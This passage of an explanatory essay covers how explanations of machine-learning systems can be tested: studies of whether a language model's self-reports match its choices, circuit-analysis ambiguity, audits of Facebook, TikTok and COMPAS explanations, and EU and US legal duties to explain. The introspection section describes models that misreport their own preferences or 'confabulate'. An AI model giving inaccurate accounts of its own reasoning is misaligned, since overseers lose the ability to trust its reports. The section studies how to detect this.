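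Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared the parts of the model that produce the choices with the parts that produce the reports. They had trained the model by adding small sets of new weights, called adapters, without changing the original weights. When they removed the adapters one layer at a time, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the first. They suggest that an accurate report requires the model to store a preference early enough for its existing language abilities to use it.

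A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately after all 40 of its layers were trained, but it did much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 were trained. Training only the later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer weights.

### The 32 pairs

For the main test, Atkinson and colleagues trained an extra adapter on top of each of the two fixed checkpoints, using the same data about one new character, and repeated this for other characters. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint described its choices accurately.

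They then scored how much each part of the extra adapter mattered for choosing and for reporting. To do this, they turned the adapter up from off to fully on in seven steps and estimated each part's contribution to the change in the output. This gave two lists of scores for each model, $d$ for decisions and $r$ for reports, which they compared using cosine similarity:

$$\text{attribution similarity} = \frac{d \cdot r}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

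A value of 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks.

| | Built on early checkpoint | Built on late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reports match choices | No | Yes |
| Average attribution similarity | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Most important layer for choices | 49 | 38 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in similarity is 0.16 to 0.36. Nobody has to read the reports to calculate the similarity, so the method could in principle apply to reports that people can't check.

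These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the adapter directly. They found the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is the study's best evidence that the two tasks share a cause.

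The test distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones. An accurate model one standard deviation below its group's average has a similarity of 0.08, the same as the inaccurate group's average. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity sufficient evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity only weak evidence that it isn't. They suggest an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports without drawing on the process they describe.

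The comparison is also confounded. Every accurate model was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so some other effect of the longer training could have raised the similarity. A further experiment avoids this problem by comparing the 100 characters within the early checkpoint alone. Similarity and accuracy were still related, which Atkinson and colleagues call "a sign of life", but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

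They add that the preferences were simple, that they studied adapters rather than whole models, and that they ran the similarity test on only one model family. In a second family, Gemma 4, they found the same early storage of preferences in a model that reported accurately, but its reports didn't lag behind its choices during training. It is unknown whether the test would work on reports about more complicated reasoning, where nobody knows the right answer.

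### Too many explanations that pass

More than one explanation can also pass internal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections. Researchers test one by removing everything else and checking whether what remains still gives the network's answers. If $S(x)$ is the circuit's answer to input $x$ and $g(x)$ is the full network's, then

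$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[S(x) = g(x)\big]$$

where $X$ is the set of test inputs and the term in the sum is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits with an error of zero.

They then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. One neuron can have several readings, depending on the cut-off for counting it as "on". Suppose its activation is $a + b$, which is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four inputs. The neuron computes a OR b if the cut-off is 0.5, but a AND b if it is 1.5. Each neuron's reading has to fit the neurons before it, but many combinations remain.

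The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The standard measure is interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose the algorithm is the exclusive-or program that computes a AND b as a step, and a researcher thinks a certain neuron holds the result of that step. The researcher runs the network on $a = b = 1$, but replaces that neuron's activation with its value from a run on $a = 1$, $b = 0$. In the program, changing a AND b from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 0 to 1, so the network's answer should change the same way. The accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

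This test is much stricter than comparing outputs because it checks the effect of each intermediate step. Yet Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both achieved perfect accuracy. They found 159 perfect ways to match the algorithms' steps to parts of the network, not counting those that were only narrower versions of others.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce them further.

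Some of these explanations may not seriously conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that may not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. A circuit that works alone shows only that its neurons could do the job, because other neurons were also active in the full network. But neither point explains why two different algorithms both passed the swap test perfectly.

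The results limit how much support an explanation gains by passing an internal test, but such a test can still refute an explanation. If no part of a network responds to swaps as the a AND b step should, the claim that the network uses that step is doubtful, however many other explanations pass.

### Stricter tests, more tests or less demanding claims

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter causal test. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states, and anyone who left out a neuron would have to show that it made no difference. This should eliminate many of the 85 circuits, because they ignore neurons that were active, but it is unclear how many would remain. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't work, since it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

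Another option is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose judging explanations on five criteria: whether the importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it stays the same when researchers repeat the analysis with different settings, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether it helps people. Their measures for the fourth criterion include necessity and sufficiency. If $M$ is the network's performance on a task, then for a set of parts $S$

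$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full network})} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{full network})}$$

Méloux and colleagues' circuit test measures something close to sufficiency, so also measuring necessity would improve it. But if a network contains two separate circuits that can each do the whole task, both have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because the network still works when either one is removed. The guarantor problem therefore also arises inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where several mechanisms often work in parallel and one can matter without being strictly necessary.

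Repeating the analysis with different settings would at least expose the problem, since different runs could yield different circuits. Barez and colleagues accept that other measures are also reasonable and that their pass thresholds may be arbitrary.

Researchers could also stop expecting a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

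A dispute about activation patching shows what would be lost by doing this. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another, as in the swap test. Researchers often look for a direction, a particular mixture of several neurons, that seems to carry the information they want, and copy that rather than whole neurons. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that patching a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism.

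Suppose a loan network has three neurons. The first and third both equal the applicant's income, in suitable units, and the second is always 0. The output is the second neuron plus the third, so income affects it only through the third. A researcher tests an equal mixture of the first two neurons. For applicants with incomes of 0 and 2, these two neurons have the values (0, 0) and (2, 0) respectively. Copying the richer applicant's value along this mixture into the poorer applicant's run changes the poorer applicant's first two neurons to (1, 1).

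The second neuron is now 1, so the output rises. This neuron could always affect the output, but its value never varies among real applicants. The network stores income in the first neuron, which affects nothing, so the researcher can mistakenly seem to have found where income is stored. No real applicant produces the values (1, 1), just as no real applicant matched some of the edited forms in deletion tests.

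Wu and colleagues, who had developed one of the criticized methods, replied in 2024, arguing in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues treat the dispute as resolved once the researchers say what they want an explanation for.

Changing the mixture is enough for an engineer who only wants to raise or lower the network's output. But the mixture doesn't help an applicant who asks how the network used their income. Explaining the decision in terms of the mixture would be wrong, because the second neuron was 0 when the network made that decision.

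## Audits of explanations given by deployed systems

Facebook, TikTok and the maker of COMPAS have published explanations of how their systems work. COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, and nobody planted a known rule in them. Researchers have still audited the explanations, with very different amounts of control over the inputs. One team bought Facebook ads and another ran TikTok accounts, but the team that studied COMPAS had only records of people whom officials had already scored.

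### Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?"

Facebook first infers a user's attributes, such as an interest in electronic music. Advertisers then choose which attributes to target, and Facebook runs auctions to match ads to users. Users who click "Why am I seeing this?" mostly learn about the advertiser's choice, for instance that Acer wants to reach people interested in electronic music.

The user can't check this, because only Facebook and Acer know what Acer asked for. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues got around this by running their own ads. They built a browser extension that recorded ads and their explanations, and 35 people used it for five months, collecting about 26,000 unique ads and explanations. The researchers then targeted these people with their own campaigns. In 96 successful experiments, they could compare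 Facebook's explanation with the targeting they had chosen.

Andreou and colleagues illustrate how an ad explanation can fail with the example of an advertiser who targets people interested in both koalas and kangaroos. The explanation is incomplete if it mentions only koalas, incorrect if it states that the advertiser wanted people interested in wallabies, and misleading if it states that the advertiser *may* have wanted them.

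Facebook's explanations were incomplete. They never showed more than one of the attributes used to target an ad. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, for example, the explanation named only instant messaging. Demographic attributes took priority over interests, and interests over behaviours. Attributes that more people had also took priority over rarer ones. If the attribute came from a data broker, the explanation named only the broker, so the user couldn't tell whether the advertiser had targeted people by income or by home ownership.

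Showing the most common attribute usually means showing the least informative one. Goga (2019), in *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, gives the example of 3,100 people in Facebook's 2017 database who lived in Idaho, were in long-distance relationships and were thinking about buying a minivan. If an advertiser targeted this group, someone who learned only that the advertiser wanted people in Idaho would have almost no idea why they had received the ad. Andreou and colleagues warn that a dishonest advertiser could target a sensitive attribute, add a very popular one, and rely on Facebook to show only the popular one.

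The explanations were also misleading about location. They always listed it as a possible reason, even though the researchers had not specified any location in these campaigns.

Facebook could reply that "one reason you are seeing this ad" leaves room for other reasons, and Andreou and colleagues accept that a short explanation can be better than a complete one. The experiments refute the natural reading of the explanation, that it gives the main things the advertiser asked for, but they don't show that the attribute Facebook named was false. They also don't reveal the first and third steps, since an advertiser doesn't see how Facebook decides that someone is interested in mobile phones, or why one ad beats another in the auction.

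### When the advertiser no longer chooses the audience

Much of the choice has since moved from the advertiser to Facebook. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, after legal settlements over discriminatory job and housing ads, among other pressures. Meta also introduced Advantage+, an AI tool that finds an audience using people's browsing, their past purchases and how similar users responded to ads, so the advertiser no longer has to specify detailed criteria.

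This weakens the 2018 method because a researcher who buys an ad through Advantage+ knows which audience they requested, such as adults in the United States, but that request no longer determines who sees the ad. An explanation that the advertiser "wants to reach adults in the United States" could be a complete and accurate account of the advertiser's choices, yet give the user almost no information about why they saw the ad.

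Castleman and Korolova looked for signs of this in 3,868 ads and their explanations, which 201 participants collected in early 2024. Some ads were clearly local, such as those for real estate or events in a particular town. One would expect their explanations to mention the area or something the user had done, but 67% gave only generic information, such as the user's age, gender, language or residence in the United States. Another 17% listed an interest and 16% listed an activity.

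They suggest that AI targeting is the cause but couldn't confirm it, because they hadn't bought the ads and Meta doesn't disclose which advertisers use Advantage+. A dentist, for example, may have let the AI find the audience, and it picked people nearby, or the dentist may have asked for people in one town and the explanation left that out, as explanations did in 2018. The 2018 team could have told these cases apart because it knew what the advertiser had requested.

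Meta added a "Your activity" section to its ad explanations in 2023. It lists things the user did that influenced the ad, using machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the ads. This is a claim about the third step, so an auditor can't test it just by buying ads and would also have to control what users do.

Castleman and Korolova did control one user action. They asked some participants, chosen at random, to mark "See less" for ads about either parenting or body weight. These are the average shares of ads on the topic, with partly related ads counting as half:

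| Topic and group | Before | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. They may be right, but on both topics the results were better for people who used the control, and a study with at most 22 ads per participant could easily miss a modest effect. They had also asked participants who saw no relevant ads to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which probably explains some of the increases.

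### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok began explaining its recommendations after new regulations called for more transparency. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited these explanations in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, using automated accounts (sockpuppets) whose every action they had programmed. Some accounts liked or shared videos or followed their creators, and others did none of these. The researchers then compared the reasons TikTok gave with what each account had done and with data about the videos.

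TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. Other reasons were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, and some of these appeared in every explanation.

The reason about comments is unusually easy to refute because it concerns the account's own history, which the researchers knew completely. They didn't need to change an input and see whether the output changed, since a single false mention would have been enough. The generic reasons are harder to fault, because a video may well be popular in the user's country. But a reason that accompanies every video doesn't explain why TikTok picked one popular video over another.

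The audit couldn't show where the false reason came from, because the 34% fits at least two possibilities. A separate program might choose from a list of stock phrases without any input from the recommender. Or the recommender might group the account with people who often comment, and the phrase might describe that group. In the second case, the explanation would be an inaccurate report of something that did affect the recommendation.

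### How long an audit stays valid

Audits like this can go out of date quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce two earlier audits of what personalises TikTok's feed (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They borrowed some measures from Mousavi and colleagues but didn't repeat that team's audit of explanations, which also relied on automated accounts and so probably faces many of the same problems.

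The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was no longer available, and the other's was missing essential parts. About one item in four on TikTok was now an ad, and the structure of the web page changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

The earlier audits found that following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen from 35% to 10%.

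It's unclear how much of this reflects a real change in TikTok's algorithm. Some results depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. When they measured the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. When they counted any matching hashtag as full similarity, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States. The earlier work also had flaws, such as accounts that watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

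Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The researchers may therefore have been measuring the effect of likes and follows that TikTok never registered. If so, watching could have seemed more influential than following simply because TikTok registered only the watching.

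The same fault could ruin an audit of explanations. If an account likes 50 cooking videos and TikTok's explanations never mention likes, they may be leaving out a real influence, or they may be correct because TikTok never received the likes. Auditors have to check both that they sent the input and that the system received it. The result about comments is less vulnerable to this fault, because missing records can't explain why TikTok cited comments that nobody made.

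### The "Not Interested" button

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used the mobile app and a more careful experimental design to test TikTok's "Not Interested" button. The button implies that users who press it will see fewer similar videos, although it isn't an explanation.

The researchers first recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok while videos played. They then sent the same data from new accounts to create clones with the same viewing history. To check the clones, they examined the next 200 videos queued for each account. Four clones had about as many cooking videos in their queues as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

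They then cloned an account that had watched a lot of cooking videos and made the clones behave differently, with two clones for each behaviour:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in their feeds |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. Since the clones started with the same history, the large differences are good evidence that the clones' actions affected their feeds, though they don't show how TikTok's algorithm uses the button.

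Kaplan and colleagues also ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting to see what happens when an account stops showing disinterest and watches videos on the topic again. They counted a relapse if the account then received significantly more of those videos than an account that continued to show disinterest. There were relapses in 11 of the 15 experiments after skipping, but in only 5 after using the button. Not every relapse is a failure, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind.

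Cloning could also improve audits of TikTok's explanations. Researchers could clone an account, use only one copy to comment on cooking videos, and see whether the feeds and the stated reasons then differ. This would test whether comments affect recommendations and whether TikTok cites comments only when the user has made them. The results might not last. Kaplan and colleagues note that they studied the algorithm at one point in time, and that real users do many things their accounts did not.

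### A formula for reoffending

COMPAS comes from a company called Northpointe, now equivant. Officials collect information about a defendant, and a program turns it into a raw score and then into a risk rating from 1 to 10. Northpointe keeps the details secret, but its guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending:

$$\text{score} = -w_1\,(\text{age}) - w_2\,(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3 V + w_4 E + w_5 N$$

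Here $V$ covers the person's history of violence, $E$ their work and education, and $N$ their history of breaking conditions such as those of probation. Each of these subscales combines several items, and each $w$ is an undisclosed weight. Under this formula, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount if nothing else changes.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested this with data from Broward County, Florida. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published, along with others from the county clerk. They couldn't invent a defendant and ask for a score, and they were missing many of the inputs:

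| Subscale | Items they had | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| Work and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

That is 11 of the 26 items behind the violent score, and 4 of the 26 behind the score for reoffending in general.

They got around this by looking only at the lowest scores. Under the formula, the subscales can only raise the score, and a later first arrest lowers it. The lowest possible score at any age therefore belongs to someone with the minimum on every subscale whose first arrest was at their current age. For that person the two ages are equal, so

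$$\text{lowest score} = -(w_1 + w_2)\,(\text{age}) + \text{constant}$$

If everyone's score is plotted against their age, the bottom edge of the points should be a straight line, whatever the secret weights are, but Rudin and colleagues found a curve. For the violent score, the edge fell by 0.205 points per year up to about age 22, then by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that. An extra year of age lowered the minimum score about eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old.

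### What the missing inputs could hide

This argument holds only if the data include, at most ages, someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not at all for work and education. They considered the assumption plausible because each item has only a few possible values and the safest one is usually common.

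If the researchers are wrong about this, a straight-line formula could still produce a curved edge. For example, the true slope could be 0.070 at every age, while all the 18-year-olds in the data gain at least half a point because they have little education or work experience. If some 22-year-olds gain nothing, the bottom edge would fall steeply between 18 and 22, much as it did in Broward County. The rest of the curve is harder to explain this way, because everyone aged 60 would have to gain about 0.9 points that some 30-year-olds don't. That could still happen, since few people are first arrested at 60 and the researchers fitted the curve to only 92 people.

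The missing inputs also make individual scores hard to interpret. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges received the lowest possible rating for violent risk. Rudin and colleagues couldn't tell whether someone had entered the data incorrectly, the program had miscalculated, or the formula actually gives that rating.

### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe later in 2020. They objected that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. The guide was for practitioners, they wrote, and "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes their main points and responds.

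Rudin and colleagues answered that the supposedly informal description was an equation. They took Jackson and Mendoza's reply to suggest that the program transforms age before weighting it, so that the formula should contain some function $f(\text{age})$ instead of age itself. Jackson and Mendoza didn't admit this outright, but they were in a position to know the formula, and in the quoted passages they defended the guide as informal, not as correct. Their reply is arguably better evidence against a linear relationship than the graph, because it doesn't depend on the missing inputs. Whatever Northpointe intended, a practitioner who took the equation literally would probably make wrong predictions about how age affects the score.

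Some of Jackson and Mendoza's other objections were useful corrections. They pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges when they concluded that the general score depended only weakly on criminal history. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship, so the weak result may have come partly from using the wrong input.

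Outsiders and equivant have also disagreed about how many inputs the COMPAS risk score uses. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, and equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that a study had wrongly treated all of them as inputs. The company says most of them record a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

### Race and the shape of the age curve

A wrong assumption about age can also distort conclusions about race. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores even after it adjusted for factors such as criminal history and age. Its analysis sorted defendants into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band as the same age.

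On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the minimum violent score is about 0.7 points higher at 19 than at 24. If both ages fall in the same band and the Black defendants in that band are younger on average, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of age to race because the two features are correlated within the band.

After subtracting their age curve, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict what remained of each score, with and without race as an input. Including race made little difference, reducing the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506 with the most accurate method. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

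The word "necessarily" matters because models with and without race fitted the records almost equally well, so the records couldn't show which was closer to the real model. COMPAS also uses the missing answers about work and education, which may be related to race. Someone who could submit invented questionnaires could change those answers and measure their effect on the score directly.

### What a pass would have meant

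The most secure findings in these audits refute claims about inputs that the researchers had set themselves. Andreou and colleagues knew which attributes they had requested, and Mousavi and colleagues knew that their account had never commented. Rudin and colleagues controlled none of the inputs, so they needed assumptions about people they couldn't fully observe, and their case became much stronger only when the developer replied.

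None of the audits confirmed an internal mechanism, and none would have even if every explanation had passed. If Facebook had listed both attributes in all 96 experiments, that would have been good evidence that its explanations report what advertisers request. But a program with no connection to the auction could produce the same explanations by copying the advertiser's order into a sentence. Similarly, TikTok could give comments as a reason only to users who had commented, even if its recommender ignored comments.

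## Legal duties to explain and the evidence regulators can get

The researchers who audited Facebook, TikTok and COMPAS had only the evidence they could buy, generate with their own accounts or find in records. Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over more. Laws also specify what some explanations must state, which makes it harder for a company to reply that its description was only informal, as Northpointe did about COMPAS.

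### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when automated systems alone make an important decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information made her credit look very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

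The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to tell her. The answer, in the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), includes claims of all three strengths from the loan example:

- a quantity claim: CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used (the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them);
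- an algorithm claim: the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to get the result;
- a behavioural claim: the Vienna court could find it clear enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The Court also ruled out simply sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company therefore has to describe the procedure it actually used, but leave out some of the detail.

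The behavioural claim fits badly with the demand to explain the procedure actually applied. The two exclusive-or programs give the same result after every possible change to a file, so a true statement about such changes can't show which program a company runs. If a national court accepts that statement alone, the company will have explained nothing about its procedure. The Court may have meant only that such a statement is a clear way to present part of an explanation. Its wording gives this reading some support, since it called the statement "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" but didn't say it was complete.

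### Who gets to check the explanation

The Vienna court worried that CK's right would be useless if companies could give false explanations and nobody could tell. It appointed an expert, who said CK would need the data the company had used, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which the company treated different data alike. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

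Suppose the stated formula averages three factors, each scored out of 10. Someone with 9, 6 and 3 should get 6, so if the list shows 4, the formula is wrong. If hundreds of varied scores all match, CK has good evidence that the formula predicts the company's scores for people like those on the list. The company might still reach the scores by different steps, but that would rarely matter to someone who wants to know what counted against her.

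The Vienna court asked whether CK must get enough information to check that it is accurate. The Court of Justice said the explanation must describe what the company actually did, but it didn't give her the list or any other means of checking. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. The authority can also demand any information it needs for its work, so officials may be able to check an explanation when the person who received it can't.

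CK could notice the problem in her own case without special access, because she could compare the good score with the refusal. The Court held that if the company's actual assessment differed from the one it described to her, the company must explain the difference.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, including many that assess people for credit or jobs. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit model.

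*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to give deployers instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must describe the system's behaviour, including how accurate it was in testing and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The provider must also describe the system's features for explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require every system to have such features.

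Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. This could mean knowing that about 30% of borrowers with a risk score of 7 fail to repay, which a bank can check against its records. It could also mean knowing why the model gave a particular applicant a 7. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that the Act sets no standard of accuracy for these interpretations and no method for verifying them. The paper argues that a map of the important parts of an image could satisfy a lenient reading of the requirement without giving anyone grounds to believe that it describes what happened inside the model.

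The Act's strongest requirements about mechanism are in its rules on technical documentation. In its wording before the July 2026 amendment, *Annex IV* requires a description of the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, and how its software components feed into one another. For an ordinary program, such a description could come close to an algorithm claim. For a neural network, a provider could describe the design and training accurately without knowing the procedure the network learned. Anthropic designed and trained Claude, but its researchers still had to trace Claude's internal features to find out how it adds.

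Article 86 gives refused applicants a narrower right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan after seeing a model's score, and the bank explains that the score was only one of several things the officer considered. Nobody can check this by querying the model, because it is a claim about the officer. The bank's records would be more useful. If officers had followed the score in 9,990 of the last 10,000 cases, the explanation would look doubtful, though the officers might have reached the same conclusions independently.

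Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR already covers decisions that automated systems make alone, so Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reasoning in *CK* should guide how courts read Article 86. That is plausible because both rights help people challenge decisions, but Article 86 doesn't contain the Court's phrase "actually applied". BEUC wants official guidelines to settle what deployers must disclose.

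### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, postpones the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14 and the documentation duty. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Under the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and never have to meet these duties for it, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

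The status of the right to an individual explanation is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, because the postponement doesn't mention it. But the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list individual explanations among the rules that authorities began to enforce that month. The right also concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then. CK's right under the GDPR doesn't depend on any of these dates.

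In the United States, creditors must already give reasons to applicants they refuse, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B. The CFPB can withdraw its guidance on how this duty applies to complex models, but the duty remains unless the statute or the regulation changes. The CFPB's sample notices show that these reasons amount roughly to a quantity claim.

### What an outsider could check

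The table sorts these duties by the strength of the claim each requires. The last column assumes an outsider can submit invented applications and see the results.

| What the law asks for | Strength of claim | What outputs could show |
|---|---|---|
| How a change in the data would have changed the result (GDPR) | Behavioural | One query can confirm or refute it |
| The system's accuracy (AI Act) | Behavioural | A representative sample with known outcomes can estimate it |
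| Which personal data the company used (GDPR) | Quantity | A changed result shows that an item mattered, but an unchanged one doesn't show that the system ignored it |
| The factors behind a credit refusal (US) | Quantity | The same |
| The main elements of a decision (AI Act) | Behavioural or quantity | Whether the named elements affect the system's output |
| The procedure actually applied (GDPR) | Algorithm | Can refute it but not confirm it |
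| The general logic of the system (AI Act) | Algorithm | Can refute it but not confirm it |
| The system's role in a decision (AI Act) | A claim about the organisation | Almost nothing |

In practice, CK couldn't submit invented applications, and most refused borrowers can't either. They can't check even the claims in the first row unless the company agrees to rerun its assessment on changed data, and then they would have to trust that it used the same model and reported the result honestly.

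### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can remove some of that need for trust. ExpProof, the system that lets a bank prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly, works in three steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. Nobody can feasibly recover the weights from the code, and the bank can't feasibly find different weights that fit it.
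2. The bank uses the model to decide on an application, then runs LIME to explain the decision.
3. It sends the customer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

In simplified form, the proof establishes three statements together:

$$c = \text{Commit}(W, s) \qquad y = f_W(x) \qquad E = \text{LIME}(f_W, x, r)$$

Here $c$ is the published code, $W$ the weights and $s$ the secret random number. The application is $x$, the decision is $y$, the explanation is $E$, and $r$ is the set of random numbers that LIME uses to make altered copies of the application.

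The proof protects customers only if they all receive the same code. Otherwise, the bank could commit to a different model for each customer. The bank also mustn't be free to choose $r$, or it could rerun LIME until it got a convenient explanation.

Even then, the proof shows only that LIME produced $E$ from the committed model. If the altered copies contain only 0s and 1s, LIME gives the same scores for exclusive-or programs A and B, because both programs return the same outputs for those copies. Two banks could run different programs, send customers the same explanation, and both prove that they had calculated it correctly. Neither proof would show how the bank's program reached its decision, which is what the customer wants to know.

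The same kind of cryptography could be more useful for behavioural claims. Suppose the bank claims that it would have approved CK with an income €5,000 higher. In principle, it could prove that the committed model approves the changed form $x'$, i.e. $f_W(x') = \text{approve}$, without revealing its formula. CK could then verify the kind of statement that the Court thought might be clear enough. A regulator would still need other evidence to verify the procedure that produces this result.

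### What the Commission can inspect

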